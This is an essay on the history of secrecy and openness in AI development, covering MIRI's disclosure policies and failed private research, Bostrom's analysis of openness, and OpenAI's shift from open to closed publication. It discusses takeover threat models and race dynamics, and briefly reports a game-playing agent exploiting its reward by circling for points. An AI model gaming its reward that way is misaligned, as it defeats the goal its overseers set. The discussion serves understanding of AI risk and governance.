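The Singularity Institute was harder to judge than a malaria charity, which can tell donors how many bed nets it has handed out. The institute wanted money to prevent a catastrophe that might be decades away, using theory that few people could follow and that it sometimes kept secret. Between 2010 and 2012, several people who took the danger seriously asked how an outsider could tell whether the institute was any good. Some of what they wanted to see was secret, but the institute had never written much of it down.

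### The argument for the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel had been the institute's director of research, so he was better placed than most critics to know its views. Its central claim was that an advanced AI without proven friendliness would probably wipe out humanity. In October 2010, Goertzel complained in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that he had never seen a clear logical argument for this claim "laid out anywhere" (Goertzel, 2010). He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on related topics, and he promised to revise his post if anyone sent him a link to such an argument.

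In the meantime, Goertzel pieced together an argument himself. Its premises were that an advanced AI would probably go through a hard takeoff, that human values are complex and fragile, and that the vast majority of possible minds do not share those values closely enough to keep people alive and happy. So unless the builders had proved that their design was friendly, the resulting superhuman AI would probably be fatal. Goertzel thought this made sense if one accepted the premises, but he did not accept them.

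The institute could have published such an argument without revealing any research, since the argument contains no instructions for building anything. Leaving critics to set out the argument themselves made the institute hard to criticise, because it could always reply that they had attacked the wrong version.

### Private assurances and open code

LessWrong members had a similar dispute about "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. One member complained that the institute had produced only two papers on the subject in six years, and argued that an organisation that hoped to carry out such a plan should be open to public scrutiny, especially if it asked for donations. Another replied that the institute was tiny and that Yudkowsky had spent nearly four years writing about rationality.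 These facts explain the small number of papers at least as well as secrecy does.

A supporter said the institute had privately assured him that it would go to great lengths to avoid doing anything nasty. He thought sincere private assurances were the best anyone could hope for. A critic answered that programmers normally show they will not run off with a project's results by releasing its code under a permissive licence, and that private assurances were worth very little by comparison. The critic had a point, because a dishonest team can give the same assurance as easily as an honest one, but would lose its advantage by publishing the code.

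Another member thought that open code would protect people only if four things were true, and gave each a probability. AI would have to improve without a sudden takeoff (40 per cent). Everyone would have to share, so that no bad organisation could add secret improvements to the public code (20 per cent). Competing AIs would have to keep one another in check at every stage (5 per cent), and it would have to be impossible to gain power by accepting less stable goals (50 per cent). Multiplied together, these probabilities come to 1 in 500.

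That sets a very high standard for openness. The critic argued only that open code would spread power more evenly than a closed project would, and never expected everyone to share. To compare the two, the member also needed to estimate how likely the closed team was to be honest, competent and able to finish first, but did not. The institute had no AI code to release in 2010, so outsiders could judge only its theory and its people.

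### Karnofsky's search for a test

Holden Karnofsky faced this problem at GiveWell, the charity evaluator he had co-founded, because people kept asking him about the institute. In May 2011 he and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, questioned Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who supported the institute. In the notes that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited together, Karnofsky said he was "struggling for a way to evaluate" the institute's team, because he saw few of the technical accomplishments he would expect.

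Karnofsky suggested a test that would leave the main research private. If the staff had unusual insight into AI, they should be able to develop and sell something useful in a harmless area, such as speech recognition or translation. Tallinn compared their work to the search for a cure for a terminal disease, which nobody would expect to yield commercial by-products. He said he had programmed for most of his life and could vouch that the staff were very intelligent and immersed in the problem.

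The test would have been fair for the institute in 2000, when it planned to build a superintelligence itself. It is less suited to judging safety theory, and better commercial AI might have sped up the technology the institute feared. Tallinn's word had some value because he had talked with the staff and understood software. But he said he knew little about their research, so he was vouching for the staff rather than their work.

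Amodei found the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI so vague that they might not apply to whatever people eventually built, a doubt that had little to do with secrecy. Later that year Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that the risks of AI deserved serious discussion, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors.

Karnofsky gave his reasons in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on LessWrong in May 2012. He called the institute's arguments too vague to rebut, and said its private arguments did not make its position clear either. He asked why a powerful AI could not work as a "tool", like Google Maps, which calculates and displays routes but leaves the driving to the user. He found practically nothing in public that addressed this question.

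Karnofsky also doubted that outside checking would be enough. He imagined the institute finishing a design, writing a formal argument that it was friendly, and having 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check it. He still put the chance of disaster at over 90 per cent if the institute then switched the machine on, because complex plans usually fail without "feedback loops". He quoted Wei Dai's observation that cryptographers often prove a system secure and later find a mistake in the proof or in their definition of security. Publishing the work would let more people look for such mistakes, but it could not replace experiments.

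Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and replied that Karnofsky's objections were either correct or "not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing", and that he was working on both problems. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour but still thought withholding money would probably help its mission more than giving it.

### Muehlhauser's rule and the turn to mathematics

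Muehlhauser had taken over the institute in late 2011 and invited questions on LessWrong. When someone asked why AI researchers did not recognise the institute's work as good, Carl Shulman, who worked there, answered that Yudkowsky had done most of the research and was reluctant to release anything he thought relevant to building AGI. Shulman thought the big issues were recruiting and "the policies of secrecy". These were connected, because talented mathematicians had little to read that might persuade them to join, and a larger staff would have had more time to write. He reported that the philosopher David Chalmers thought the institute's decision theory was a major advance but was frustrated that the institute had not done more to communicate it to academics.

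Dai asked the institute to explain its strategic decisions, perhaps by publishing the minutes of its board meetings. Muehlhauser admitted that he was starting from "pretty close to 0 on transparency" and promised progress reports and financial documents. He opposed publishing minutes because he would then have to defend every decision to people who had not heard the reasons. He also expected to learn more from an hour each with Nick Bostrom and Paul Christiano, a young AI theorist, than from four hours writing for strangers.

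Dai pointed out that Yudkowsky had once resisted explaining his decision theory on LessWrong because it would take a long series of posts. The discussions that followed had led to progress and attracted people who became the institute's research associates. Muehlhauser thought this had worked because people could agree on what counted as a result in decision theory, whereas it might be years before anyone knew whether a strategy was right. This is a good reason to expect less from publishing strategy, but it also means an institute working alone could follow a bad strategy for years without finding out.

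In early 2013 he said the institute would decide "on a case-by-case basis" whether to keep a research result secret, and would discuss low-risk questions in public. He was due to meet Yudkowsky and a few others the following week about one piece of work. He did not expect the institute's AI design to be ahead of everyone else's, so he wanted good relations with leading AI researchers and hoped to share safety work with them, while watching for information hazards.

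The rule was sensible, but outsiders could not tell how the institute applied it. If it published four papers in a year, it might have withheld no others, or twenty. It could have disclosed how many results it was withholding, and the general reason for each, without describing any of them.

That year the institute, now called MIRI, moved most of its effort to technical research. It held workshops where visiting mathematicians worked on problems such as how a program could reason about its own future versions. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records how Muehlhauser explained the change to Karnofsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher. He thought nobody else would do the technical work, and that some strategic questions could be answered only by trying to design a friendly AI. Mathematics also attracted more able people than strategy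 did, and academics took it more seriously. Other organisations had taken over much of the community-building and strategy research.

Published mathematics partly solved the problem of outside judgement, because a reader who distrusts an institute can still check its theorems. Checking them does not show whether they will make AI safer, which Steinhardt and Amodei argued about for much of the meeting. Karnofsky also asked whether MIRI was producing public goods or preparing to build its own AI. Yudkowsky said the AI did not have to come out of "MIRI's basement", but he had little hope of handing safety results to a careless project at the last minute. He thought only a project that had worried about safety from the start could use them.

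### The 2018 policy

MIRI's staff grew more worried that time was short, and said in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) that they now gave AGI a moderately higher chance of arriving before 2035. They also began a new line of research that year. On 22 November 2018 Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser, announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless somebody decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Under Muehlhauser's policy, staff had instead considered the case for secrecy result by result.

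In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) disclosed the existence and general aims of MIRI's new research but would not share the technical details. MIRI wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by adjusting them in many small steps to reduce their errors. Soares hoped for a method whose workings people could understand from the beginning. His staff were writing experimental software, much of it in the programming language Haskell. MIRI continued to publish some of its other work.

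Soares explained the danger with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic calculates a lower and an upper limit for each answer, so that users know how large the error could be. It doesn't make computers faster, and Soares thought that if MIRI's discoveries were like that, it ought to spread them widely. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it helped researchers invent machine learning, which can. He thought nobody could tell beforehand which kind of discovery MIRI would make, and that finding out might take years.

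He conceded that this mattered less if AGI was close, because a new theory would have little time to influence how others built it. But MIRI's researchers disagreed about the timing, and he did not want to rely on a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

Most of Soares's other reasons concerned speed. Writing for outsiders took time, and he doubted they gained much from half-formed ideas. Michael Faraday had filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism before James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations, and Soares thought most scientists could safely wait for the equations. He also reported that researchers avoided whole areas of thought when they feared an idea might be dangerous. They said they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private.

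These are reasons for a group to work quietly for a while, but they do not explain why it should refuse to show its notes to a competent stranger who asks. Soares needed the argument about danger to explain that refusal, and he said he was not trying to make a case that would convince every rational person.

He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, to get useful criticism and to raise money, and it would do less to help people working on the same problems elsewhere. Privacy would also create social difficulties and administrative work. He said MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier because of these drawbacks. By 2018 it had more money and saw outreach as less central to its work. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the policy the most extreme reaction yet to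 fears about the misuse of AI.

### Money and recruits

The annual fundraiser opened within days of the announcement, so donors could respond at once. According to MIRI (2018), 345 people gave $946,981, well above the first target of $500,000 but short of the second, $1.2 million. *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* records that 251 people had given $589,248 two years earlier. But the fundraiser in between had brought in about $2.5 million, when cryptocurrency prices were rising fast and several donors had become rich. These totals therefore cannot isolate the effect of secrecy, but they show that it did not drive most donors away.

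MIRI also came close to its hiring goal. At the end of 2017 it hoped to add about ten research staff in two years. By the end of 2019 it had added eight and was expecting a ninth, which would bring the research team to 20. It might have found more or better people if candidates had been able to read the research first.

By 2020 most of MIRI's money came from a few large sources. Open Philanthropy gave $4.38 million of the roughly $6.4 million MIRI received that year. Open Philanthropy had grown out of GiveWell, and Karnofsky was one of its leaders. In 2017 it had given MIRI a large grant, partly because a respected machine learning researcher had praised MIRI's published paper on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

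MIRI's open research had therefore helped to pay for its secret research. A new group without such a paper might have had much more trouble funding secret work. Large funders can also question staff in private or hire an expert, while someone who gives $500 mostly has to trust the staff's judgement.

### Why the research failed

In December 2020 Soares reported that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". According to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. It had moved too slowly for the time they thought remained. Some staff were leaving, some wanted to rescue the project, and others were trying something else. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year on all its activities, including moving staff during the pandemic.

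Soares was not sure why the project had failed. He thought the team might have carried it out badly, the subject might have been too hard, or the theory behind it might have been wrong. If the theory was wrong, other people should avoid it, but if the team had made avoidable mistakes, somebody else might succeed. Nobody outside MIRI could investigate, because it had not published the theory or the experiments. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* treats the secrecy as understandable but complains that in some areas "nobody really knows what they've tried".

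Scientists often learn from failures that others describe, so this was a loss. The failure also weakened the case for continued secrecy but did not remove it, because a method that cannot make AI safe might still contain a trick that makes AI more capable.

The evidence does not show that secrecy caused the failure itself. Replacing gradient descent was an extremely ambitious aim for some 20 people, and the leading AI systems of 2026 still depend on it. MIRI's public work in the same years did not solve the problem of making AI safe either. That work included Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames", a new way to describe an agent and its surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy's "infra-Bayesianism", a theory of reasoning for agents that may not have thought of the right explanation. No similar team tried MIRI's secret idea in public, so we cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the difficulty of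 the subject.

A smaller, later project offers better evidence that secrecy let mistakes last longer. Thomas Kwa worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023 in a group of about six young researchers, whom Soares advised. Members needed Soares's approval to share his ideas outside the group. Several of Kwa's teammates joined the online discussion *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). In it, Kwa recalled that the group eventually showed the work to Buck Shlegeris, a former MIRI researcher, who found enough problems that Kwa would have left the project sooner if he had heard about them earlier.

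Kwa thought the group had been too cautious. It had feared that Soares's way of thinking would spread from safety researchers to OpenAI and speed up the development of more powerful AI. Looking back, he guessed that this way of thinking had a 15 per cent chance of being useful for that purpose. If it was useful, he put the chance of it spreading at 15 per cent if the group was careful and 50 per cent if members talked to many people without publishing. The total risk was therefore about 2 per cent with care and 7.5 per cent with free discussion. During the project he would have tripled both figures, because he had been more confident that the methods were useful.

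Whether a difference of five or six percentage points justifies a year of isolation depends on how much harm a leak would do and how much the criticism would help. Kwa admitted that he could hardly tell a 10 per cent chance from a 1 per cent chance in such matters. He suggested that a group could work in public until it started to get impressive results, then go private. This would allow early criticism, though a rival who had followed the public stage would know where to look.

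His colleagues did not all agree. Jeremy Gillen found the security rules "basically reasonable" and said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life, although he also called the project a failure if judged by whether it solved any part of the problem. Peter Barnett's view was somewhere between the two. Kwa and Barnett also blamed the team's inexperience and poor communication with Soares, so outside criticism would have removed only some of the difficulties.

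### Working behind closed doors

Secrecy inside MIRI had begun before Soares announced it. Jessica Taylor, who did research there from 2015 to 2017, described it in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a closely connected organisation that ran training workshops. She wrote that many colleagues had secret projects, and that managers told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because anyone with a secret project might then have to admit having one. Researchers were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could introduce people with similar projects.

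At the retreats Soares described, people felt free because they knew their ideas would not be shared outside, but the rules Taylor described hid researchers' work from their own colleagues. Secrecy from outsiders may help members of a group talk, but if they also hide their work from each other, they lose their remaining critics. Soares had reason to value good colleagues, since he credited the progress of the new research partly to unexpected connections between its different strands.

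She also wrote that people discouraged her from publishing a blog post about when AI might arrive, because discussing the question seriously could make AI arrive sooner. She later published similar forecasts and invited readers to judge how dangerous they were. She said the rules themselves made it hard to complain about them, and she came to fear that ordinary acts such as writing a post could destroy the world. She had a severe mental health crisis in late 2017 and thought this atmosphere had contributed to it.

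Others disputed that. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued that a different social circle and its ideas better explained her crisis and several others. In *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, a reply from MIRI's side called many of her claims "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". One person's recollection is not enough to establish what caused an illness. Her description of the rules is easier to assess, and it fits Kwa's later remark that former employees had told him about working on one piece of a project without knowing its purpose.

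Kwa described a less dramatic effect on morale. Before sharing an idea, he had to work out how much of it came from something Soares had said, and this took such a long conversation that people mostly shared nothing. Soares later explained that he had made the agreement with Vivek Hebbar, the group's first member, and had let Hebbar decide what the others could say. He thought the rest of the team may not have known this. People who are unsure what a confidentiality rule covers tend to keep too much secret, since they can get into trouble for leaking information but not for withholding it.

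### From secret research to public campaigning

MIRI's leaders have been clearer about the failure of the research than about the policy of keeping it secret. Soares did not include secrecy among the causes he suggested for the failure in 2020. In 2023 he still defended some caution, saying that he might have ideas that could speed up AI if he worked on them, though he was not confident that any particular one would succeed, since most ideas don't.

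Yudkowsky and MIRI changed their minds about where they could be useful. In 2000, Yudkowsky opposed coercion against other people's technology and advised supporters to keep away from politicians and television. He later needed both, having called in *Time* magazine for governments to shut down all large AI training runs. MIRI then said in a 2024 update that it expected policy and communications to become a higher priority than research.

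In September 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. It became a bestseller. Goertzel had complained fifteen years earlier that nobody had written out the Scary Idea, and the public could now judge its premises in a book-length version. By 2026 MIRI was also using its website to promote *The AI Doc*, a documentary about AI.

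Donors can observe campaigning more easily than secret research, but they still have to guess what it will achieve. MIRI did not hold a formal fundraiser in the winter of 2020 because its plans were unsettled. When it asked the public for money again in 2025, a commenter on MIRI's side of the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* admitted that he had no good comparison to help outsiders judge its next projects, because MIRI planned to try new things. He suggested the book as the best available comparison, since it had also been new to MIRI.

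## Which parts of AI development should be open: from Bostrom's analysis to OpenAI

MIRI's 2018 policy applied one default to most of its new research. Nick Bostrom had already argued that a project should decide separately about each thing it could publish. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he wrote that openness has several dimensions and that each comes in degrees. Even the most open laboratories of the time could have gone further, for example by putting live microphones in their meeting rooms.

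### Bostrom's separate verdicts

| What a project could share | Bostrom's view of the effects |
|---|---|
| Code, algorithms and scientific ideas | Good in the near term, but dangerous close to superintelligence because it tightens the race |
| Data | Much like code, though many data sets suit only one application and some contain private information |
| Safety techniques | Good, unless they reveal too much about the rest of the system |
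| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed, since they help society prepare but may intensify the race |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good, because they build trust and attract support to projects with widely shared aims |

In the short term, Bostrom thought nearly any increase in openness would help. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so free code lets more people use what already exists. Over several years the effect is less clear, because a company that has to give its ideas away earns less from them and may spend less on research. Bostrom guessed that a laboratory that chose to be open would still speed up progress, and that faster progress would do more good than harm for some time.

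Bostrom's long-term verdict depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year, so people alive today might gain a great deal if a superintelligence that could extend their lives arrived sooner. If future generations count equally, a few years' delay matters little compared with the risk that developing superintelligence ends in disaster. His warnings about code mostly concern that risk.

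Openness about capabilities and openness about code can also have opposite effects on a government's decision to take over a laboratory. A government that knows what the laboratory's systems can do can see when to take it over. If the code is already public and people in many countries are working on it, the government has less to gain from a takeover.

### The leader's room to pause

Bostrom's main argument against open code is that it would leave more teams close behind the leader in the last stage of a race, because teams with the same algorithms would be separated only by computing power and data. Suppose developers can design and test an AI's controls only after the rest of it works, and need six months to do so. A team with a one-year lead can do this work and still finish first. If publishing its code has cut the lead to two months, it must skip the work or let a less careful team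 overtake it.

The same problem arises if safety reduces performance. Bostrom imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Only a leader far ahead of its rivals could accept the slower AI for a while and use the time to find a better method, or to negotiate an agreement that prevented anyone from launching the unsafe version.

A lead improves safety only if the leader uses the extra time for safety work, and a reckless team with a two-year lead may be as dangerous as one in a close race. The argument is therefore a reason for a careful leader to keep its code private, but it does not resolve Hibbard's question of how anyone would know that the leader is careful.

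The best-known reason for open code was the fear of monopoly. Bostrom quoted Elon Musk as saying that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Bostrom agreed that openness makes it less likely that a small group will capture the future. But he thought openness also makes a "singleton" less likely, meaning a world where a single decision-making body at the top can settle global conflicts. Such a body could be democratic. Without one, if some technology makes attack much easier than defence, one of many independent groups will probably use it eventually.

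Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check. If developers all start from the same public code, their AIs may share the same flaw. Even a stable balance among AIs might not benefit people. He pointed out that competition among modern humans did little to help the other human species that once lived alongside them.

Openness also changes which groups are likely to win, which Bostrom illustrated with a small model. In it, an AI requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. A group of *n* researchers then has a probability of 1 − e^(−*rny*) of finding a given idea within *y* years, and the probability that it finds all *k* ideas is that number raised to the power *k*. If *ry* is 0.1, a lone researcher has a 9.5 per cent chance of finding one idea and a group of ten has a 63 per cent chance. If the AI needs five ideas, the group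 has about a 10 per cent chance of finding them all, while the lone researcher's chance is less than 1 in 100,000.

Secrecy therefore strongly favours large groups. If everyone publishes, a small group may need to add only the final idea, and its chance of winning is roughly proportional to its size. This assumes that ideas are the bottleneck. If the bottleneck is computing power, as the cost of frontier AI suggests, then sharing ideas favours whoever owns the most computers.

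### What outsiders add

Bostrom took the case for outside scrutiny more seriously than the case for many competing AIs. Secrecy keeps outsiders from helping to make a system safer or more powerful, but he thought safety might benefit more from their help. Developers soon find out if they have overestimated what their system can do, because it fails at the task, but they may not find out that they have overestimated its safety until something goes wrong. Outsiders are also less likely to have money at stake in making the system more powerful.

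This might leave an exceptionally careful group worse off, since the newcomers would on average be less careful than its members. Bostrom added in a note that most groups will consider themselves exceptionally careful whether or not they are.

Bostrom favoured partial openness, in which outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. Much of this scrutiny, like the inspections Hibbard proposed in 2003, does not require publishing the code.

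He also considered starting open and closing later. If advanced AI is decades away, today's discoveries will have spread to everyone by then, so publishing them now does not make the final race closer. But a project that is free to close later has not really committed itself to sharing. If it closed, people who wanted openness as protection against monopoly would lose that protection when they needed it.

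In August 2016 Victoria Krakovna, who had wished that Hibbard's petition separated its demands, distinguished between strategic and technical information about AI. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) takes its title from the mathematical term for a set that is both closed and open. Strategic information includes goals, timelines and the membership of ethics boards, and Krakovna agreed with Bostrom that projects should generally share it. Technical information includes papers, data and code.

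She thought papers and data were less dangerous than code, because readers often struggle to reproduce a neural network from its description. She opposed releasing everything needed to run an AGI, but did not want all code kept secret. A project could publish the objective function, which defines what the AI tries to achieve, while withholding the part of the program that achieves it. The public could then judge whether the goal represented its values.

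This works less well for the systems developers later built. A language model is first trained to predict the next word, then to give answers that human raters or another trained model rate highly, so people can learn little about the finished model's behaviour from the code alone. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, sets out how the company's models should behave and is closer to what Krakovna wanted. Readers can dispute its contents, but they have to test the models to learn whether the models follow it.

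### OpenAI's promise and Alexander's reply

Bostrom and Krakovna were both writing about a choice that OpenAI, a new laboratory, had just made. The earliest message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* dates from May 2015. In it, Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. In 2000, Yudkowsky had given Leitl a similar reason for joining the race, but the resemblance is no evidence that Altman got the idea from Yudkowsky.

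The laboratory launched on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit. OpenAI (2015) announced that it would "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Altman went further, telling the journalist Steven Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. But the certificate of incorporation, signed three days before the launch, commits the organisation only to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The certificate appears in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity regulator.

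Levy asked whether this openness would help a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good and that many AIs would restrain the occasional bad one. Hibbard and Cascio had made a similar argument.

Scott Alexander replied six days after OpenAI's launch in *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015). He imagined that the elites of the 1920s were so afraid of one country monopolising uranium that they invented an atomic bomb anyone could build from car parts. The bomb would destroy half the planet if someone built it slightly wrong. The elites posted the instructions to every household, and everyone was dead within a week.

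Alexander worried more about "Dr. Amoral", who wants to finish first and does not think about control, than about "Dr. Evil". He thought that even a villain who could control the first superintelligence would have solved most of the problem. "Dr. Good" discovers the principles of AI and wants to test them for years before building anything, but if she publishes them, Dr. Amoral can use them the same day. Open code would therefore let the most careless person determine how fast AI is developed.

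Alexander's argument assumed that AI would go through a hard takeoff and that a powerful AI would be difficult to control. He said Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff, and he used evolution as evidence for one. It took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands to get from there to nuclear weapons. If AI instead improved slowly and stayed easy to control, he thought OpenAI's approach made the most sense.

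Alexander dismissed the worry about monopoly. If a company slowly became too powerful, he argued, the government could regulate it or break it up. A company could become too powerful before the government reacted only in a fast takeoff, and then publishing the research would be dangerous anyway. This argument does not cover a company that entrenches itself over ten years and gains the government's protection along the way, or a government that is itself the monopolist. Alexander could reply that either is better than extinction, but that comparison also depends on how likely each outcome is, which he did not estimate.

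A reader called Daniel made a good objection in the comments on Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex. He argued that if programs get harder to control as they become more intelligent, OpenAI should see this in programs about as intelligent as a rat, and could alert everyone in time by publishing the results. Alexander doubted that the warning would come, and used evolution as an analogy. Animals evolved a desire for sex because it led them to reproduce, and this worked well in flatworms, rats and monkeys, failing only when one species became clever enough to invent contraception.

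A year later OpenAI published an example that supports Daniel's case. It had trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and the program learned to steer the boat in circles around a lagoon, hitting the same targets without finishing the race. Researchers could therefore see a simple system exploit a badly chosen goal long before any system was dangerous, though the more serious failures might not also appear early.

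### Sutskever's email

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's competing AI laboratory, DeepMind, sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay on 2 January 2016. He warned that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" and might be very dangerous, and cited the essay for the more obvious arguments. Musk forwarded the message, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied to him, copying Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder. The exchange became a document in Musk's lawsuit, and Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces it.

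Sutskever began by summarising "the article" as arguing that if a hard takeoff occurs, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person who has enough hardware build an unsafe one. These are Alexander's two assumptions and his conclusion. Sutskever then wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He explained that "open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" less than an hour after Hassabis had written.

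An argument from the early singularity community therefore reached the people who ran OpenAI. Alexander had credited the idea of a hard takeoff to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Hassabis sent Alexander's essay to the founders, and Sutskever restated its argument. Bostrom's own paper played no part in this exchange because it first appeared, as a technical report, later in 2016. The paper does consider the approach Sutskever planned, which was to start open and close later.

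It is harder to show that the essay changed the founders' minds. Before the launch, Altman had proposed requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released technology that might endanger humanity, according to correspondence that OpenAI later published. In *Inside OpenAI* (Fan, 2015), founding member Andrej Karpathy said that OpenAI would share its work by default but was "not obligated to share everything", and that in this sense its name was a misnomer. He seems to have given the interview two days before Alexander's essay appeared. The founders had already made an exception to openness, and the essay gave them a clear reason for it.

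Hassabis also stood to gain from the argument, though it may still be right. DeepMind was widely considered the leader, and a leader benefits when its rivals decide that publishing is dangerous.

In his last sentence, Sutskever gave a less idealistic reason for openness. He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI (2024) quoted the email in a March 2024 post answering Musk's lawsuit, but ended the quotation just before those words. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, included them when he quoted the email the next day. Bostrom had noted the same motive: talented young researchers want to publish to build their reputations, so a laboratory that wants to hire them has a selfish reason to let them.

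The public heard little about the planned change. In September 2016, eight months after the email, OpenAI applied for tax exemption as a charity. In the application, it called regular sharing of its research "central to the mission" and promised to release software under open-source licences, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It also said that it did not plan to develop commercial products. The founders may have meant all of this for the near future, but donors and recruits could not have known that the founders had privately agreed it was temporary. By August 2017, when it filed its California form, OpenAI described its work in terms of openly sharing its "plans and capabilities", which is strategic information in Krakovna's scheme.

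Some critics thought closing the code would not be enough. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a LessWrong post, argued that DeepMind had once been far enough ahead to stop and check its work, and that OpenAI had removed this safety margin by becoming a credible competitor. The post argued that publishing results also helped others catch up. It complained that Open Philanthropy had just made its largest grant ever to OpenAI, in return for a board seat for Holden Karnofsky. It conceded that if OpenAI's research had nothing to do with superintelligence, sharing it was better than keeping it private.

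### The Charter and GPT-2

OpenAI announced the change in its Charter of April 2018. It still published most of its research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns, though sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. This is close to Bostrom's division. OpenAI also promised to stop competing with any careful project with similar values that came near to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Bostrom had recommended pledges of this kind, which should lower the factor called enmity in Armstrong's race model.

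The first prominent test came on 14 February 2019 with GPT-2, a model trained to continue text by predicting the next word in eight million web pages. OpenAI published a paper about it but released only a small version, and withheld the training data and training code. It feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. Over the next nine months it released larger versions in stages.

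| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the largest public version |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

Staged release was supposed to give people time to study each version before the next came out. Researchers at Cornell University asked readers to rate the credibility of the model's text on a ten-point scale. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, so the largest was only slightly more credible than the one before it. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 per cent of the largest model's output, but OpenAI considered it too unreliable to use alone. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

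Many machine learning researchers disliked the decision from the start. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed research at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing its work. Hugh Zhang, writing in the online magazine *The Gradient*, compared GPT-2 to the image editor Photoshop. People had learned to distrust photographs because they knew Photoshop existed, and he thought they would learn to distrust text if anyone could try the model.

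OpenAI replied that it was mainly experimenting with how to release such models responsibly before the stakes became higher. This is a fair defence, since it is better to practise on a model that turns out to be harmless. It also means that the absence of misuse did not prove either side right. Nine months was a short time, and the people most likely to misuse the model may not have been able to run it well.

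OpenAI also had only partial control over the delay. In August, two recent Brown University graduates released their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy, built from the published description with about $50,000 worth of computing. Krakovna had expected publishing papers to be fairly safe because results were hard to reproduce, but this copy appeared within six months of the paper.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 resembled what Sutskever had recommended, but the reasons it gave were different and had little to do with a hard takeoff. OpenAI was worried about people misusing a weak model, whereas Alexander and Sutskever had worried about people losing control of a strong one.

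### Safety and competition

Some critics suspected that OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 was really meant to attract publicity. A month after announcing the model, OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. But OpenAI released the full model for free in November, which it probably would not have done if it had been protecting a product.

The motives became harder to separate with GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI kept the model on its own computers and charged customers to use it. It said that the income would pay for research, that few people could afford to run so large a model, and that it could cut off anyone who abused the service. All three reasons were true and supported the same policy, so the policy doesn't show which mattered most.

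In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or methods. As reasons, it cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Sutskever told *The Verge* that competition was then a more important reason than safety, though he expected this to change. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly. Since he had planned in 2016 to share less for safety reasons, his statement is strong evidence that competition was the main reason for withholding the details in 2023.

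Bostrom's paper offers a way to judge OpenAI's decision about what to disclose about GPT-4, whatever the motive. OpenAI published a long account of the model's abilities and risks, which Bostrom would have approved of, though a company also has commercial reasons to advertise what its product can do. OpenAI withheld the technical details that would help rivals most, which could make people safer only if it used its lead to be careful. It reported spending about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before release, but during those months it also launched ChatGPT, which set off a much more intense race.

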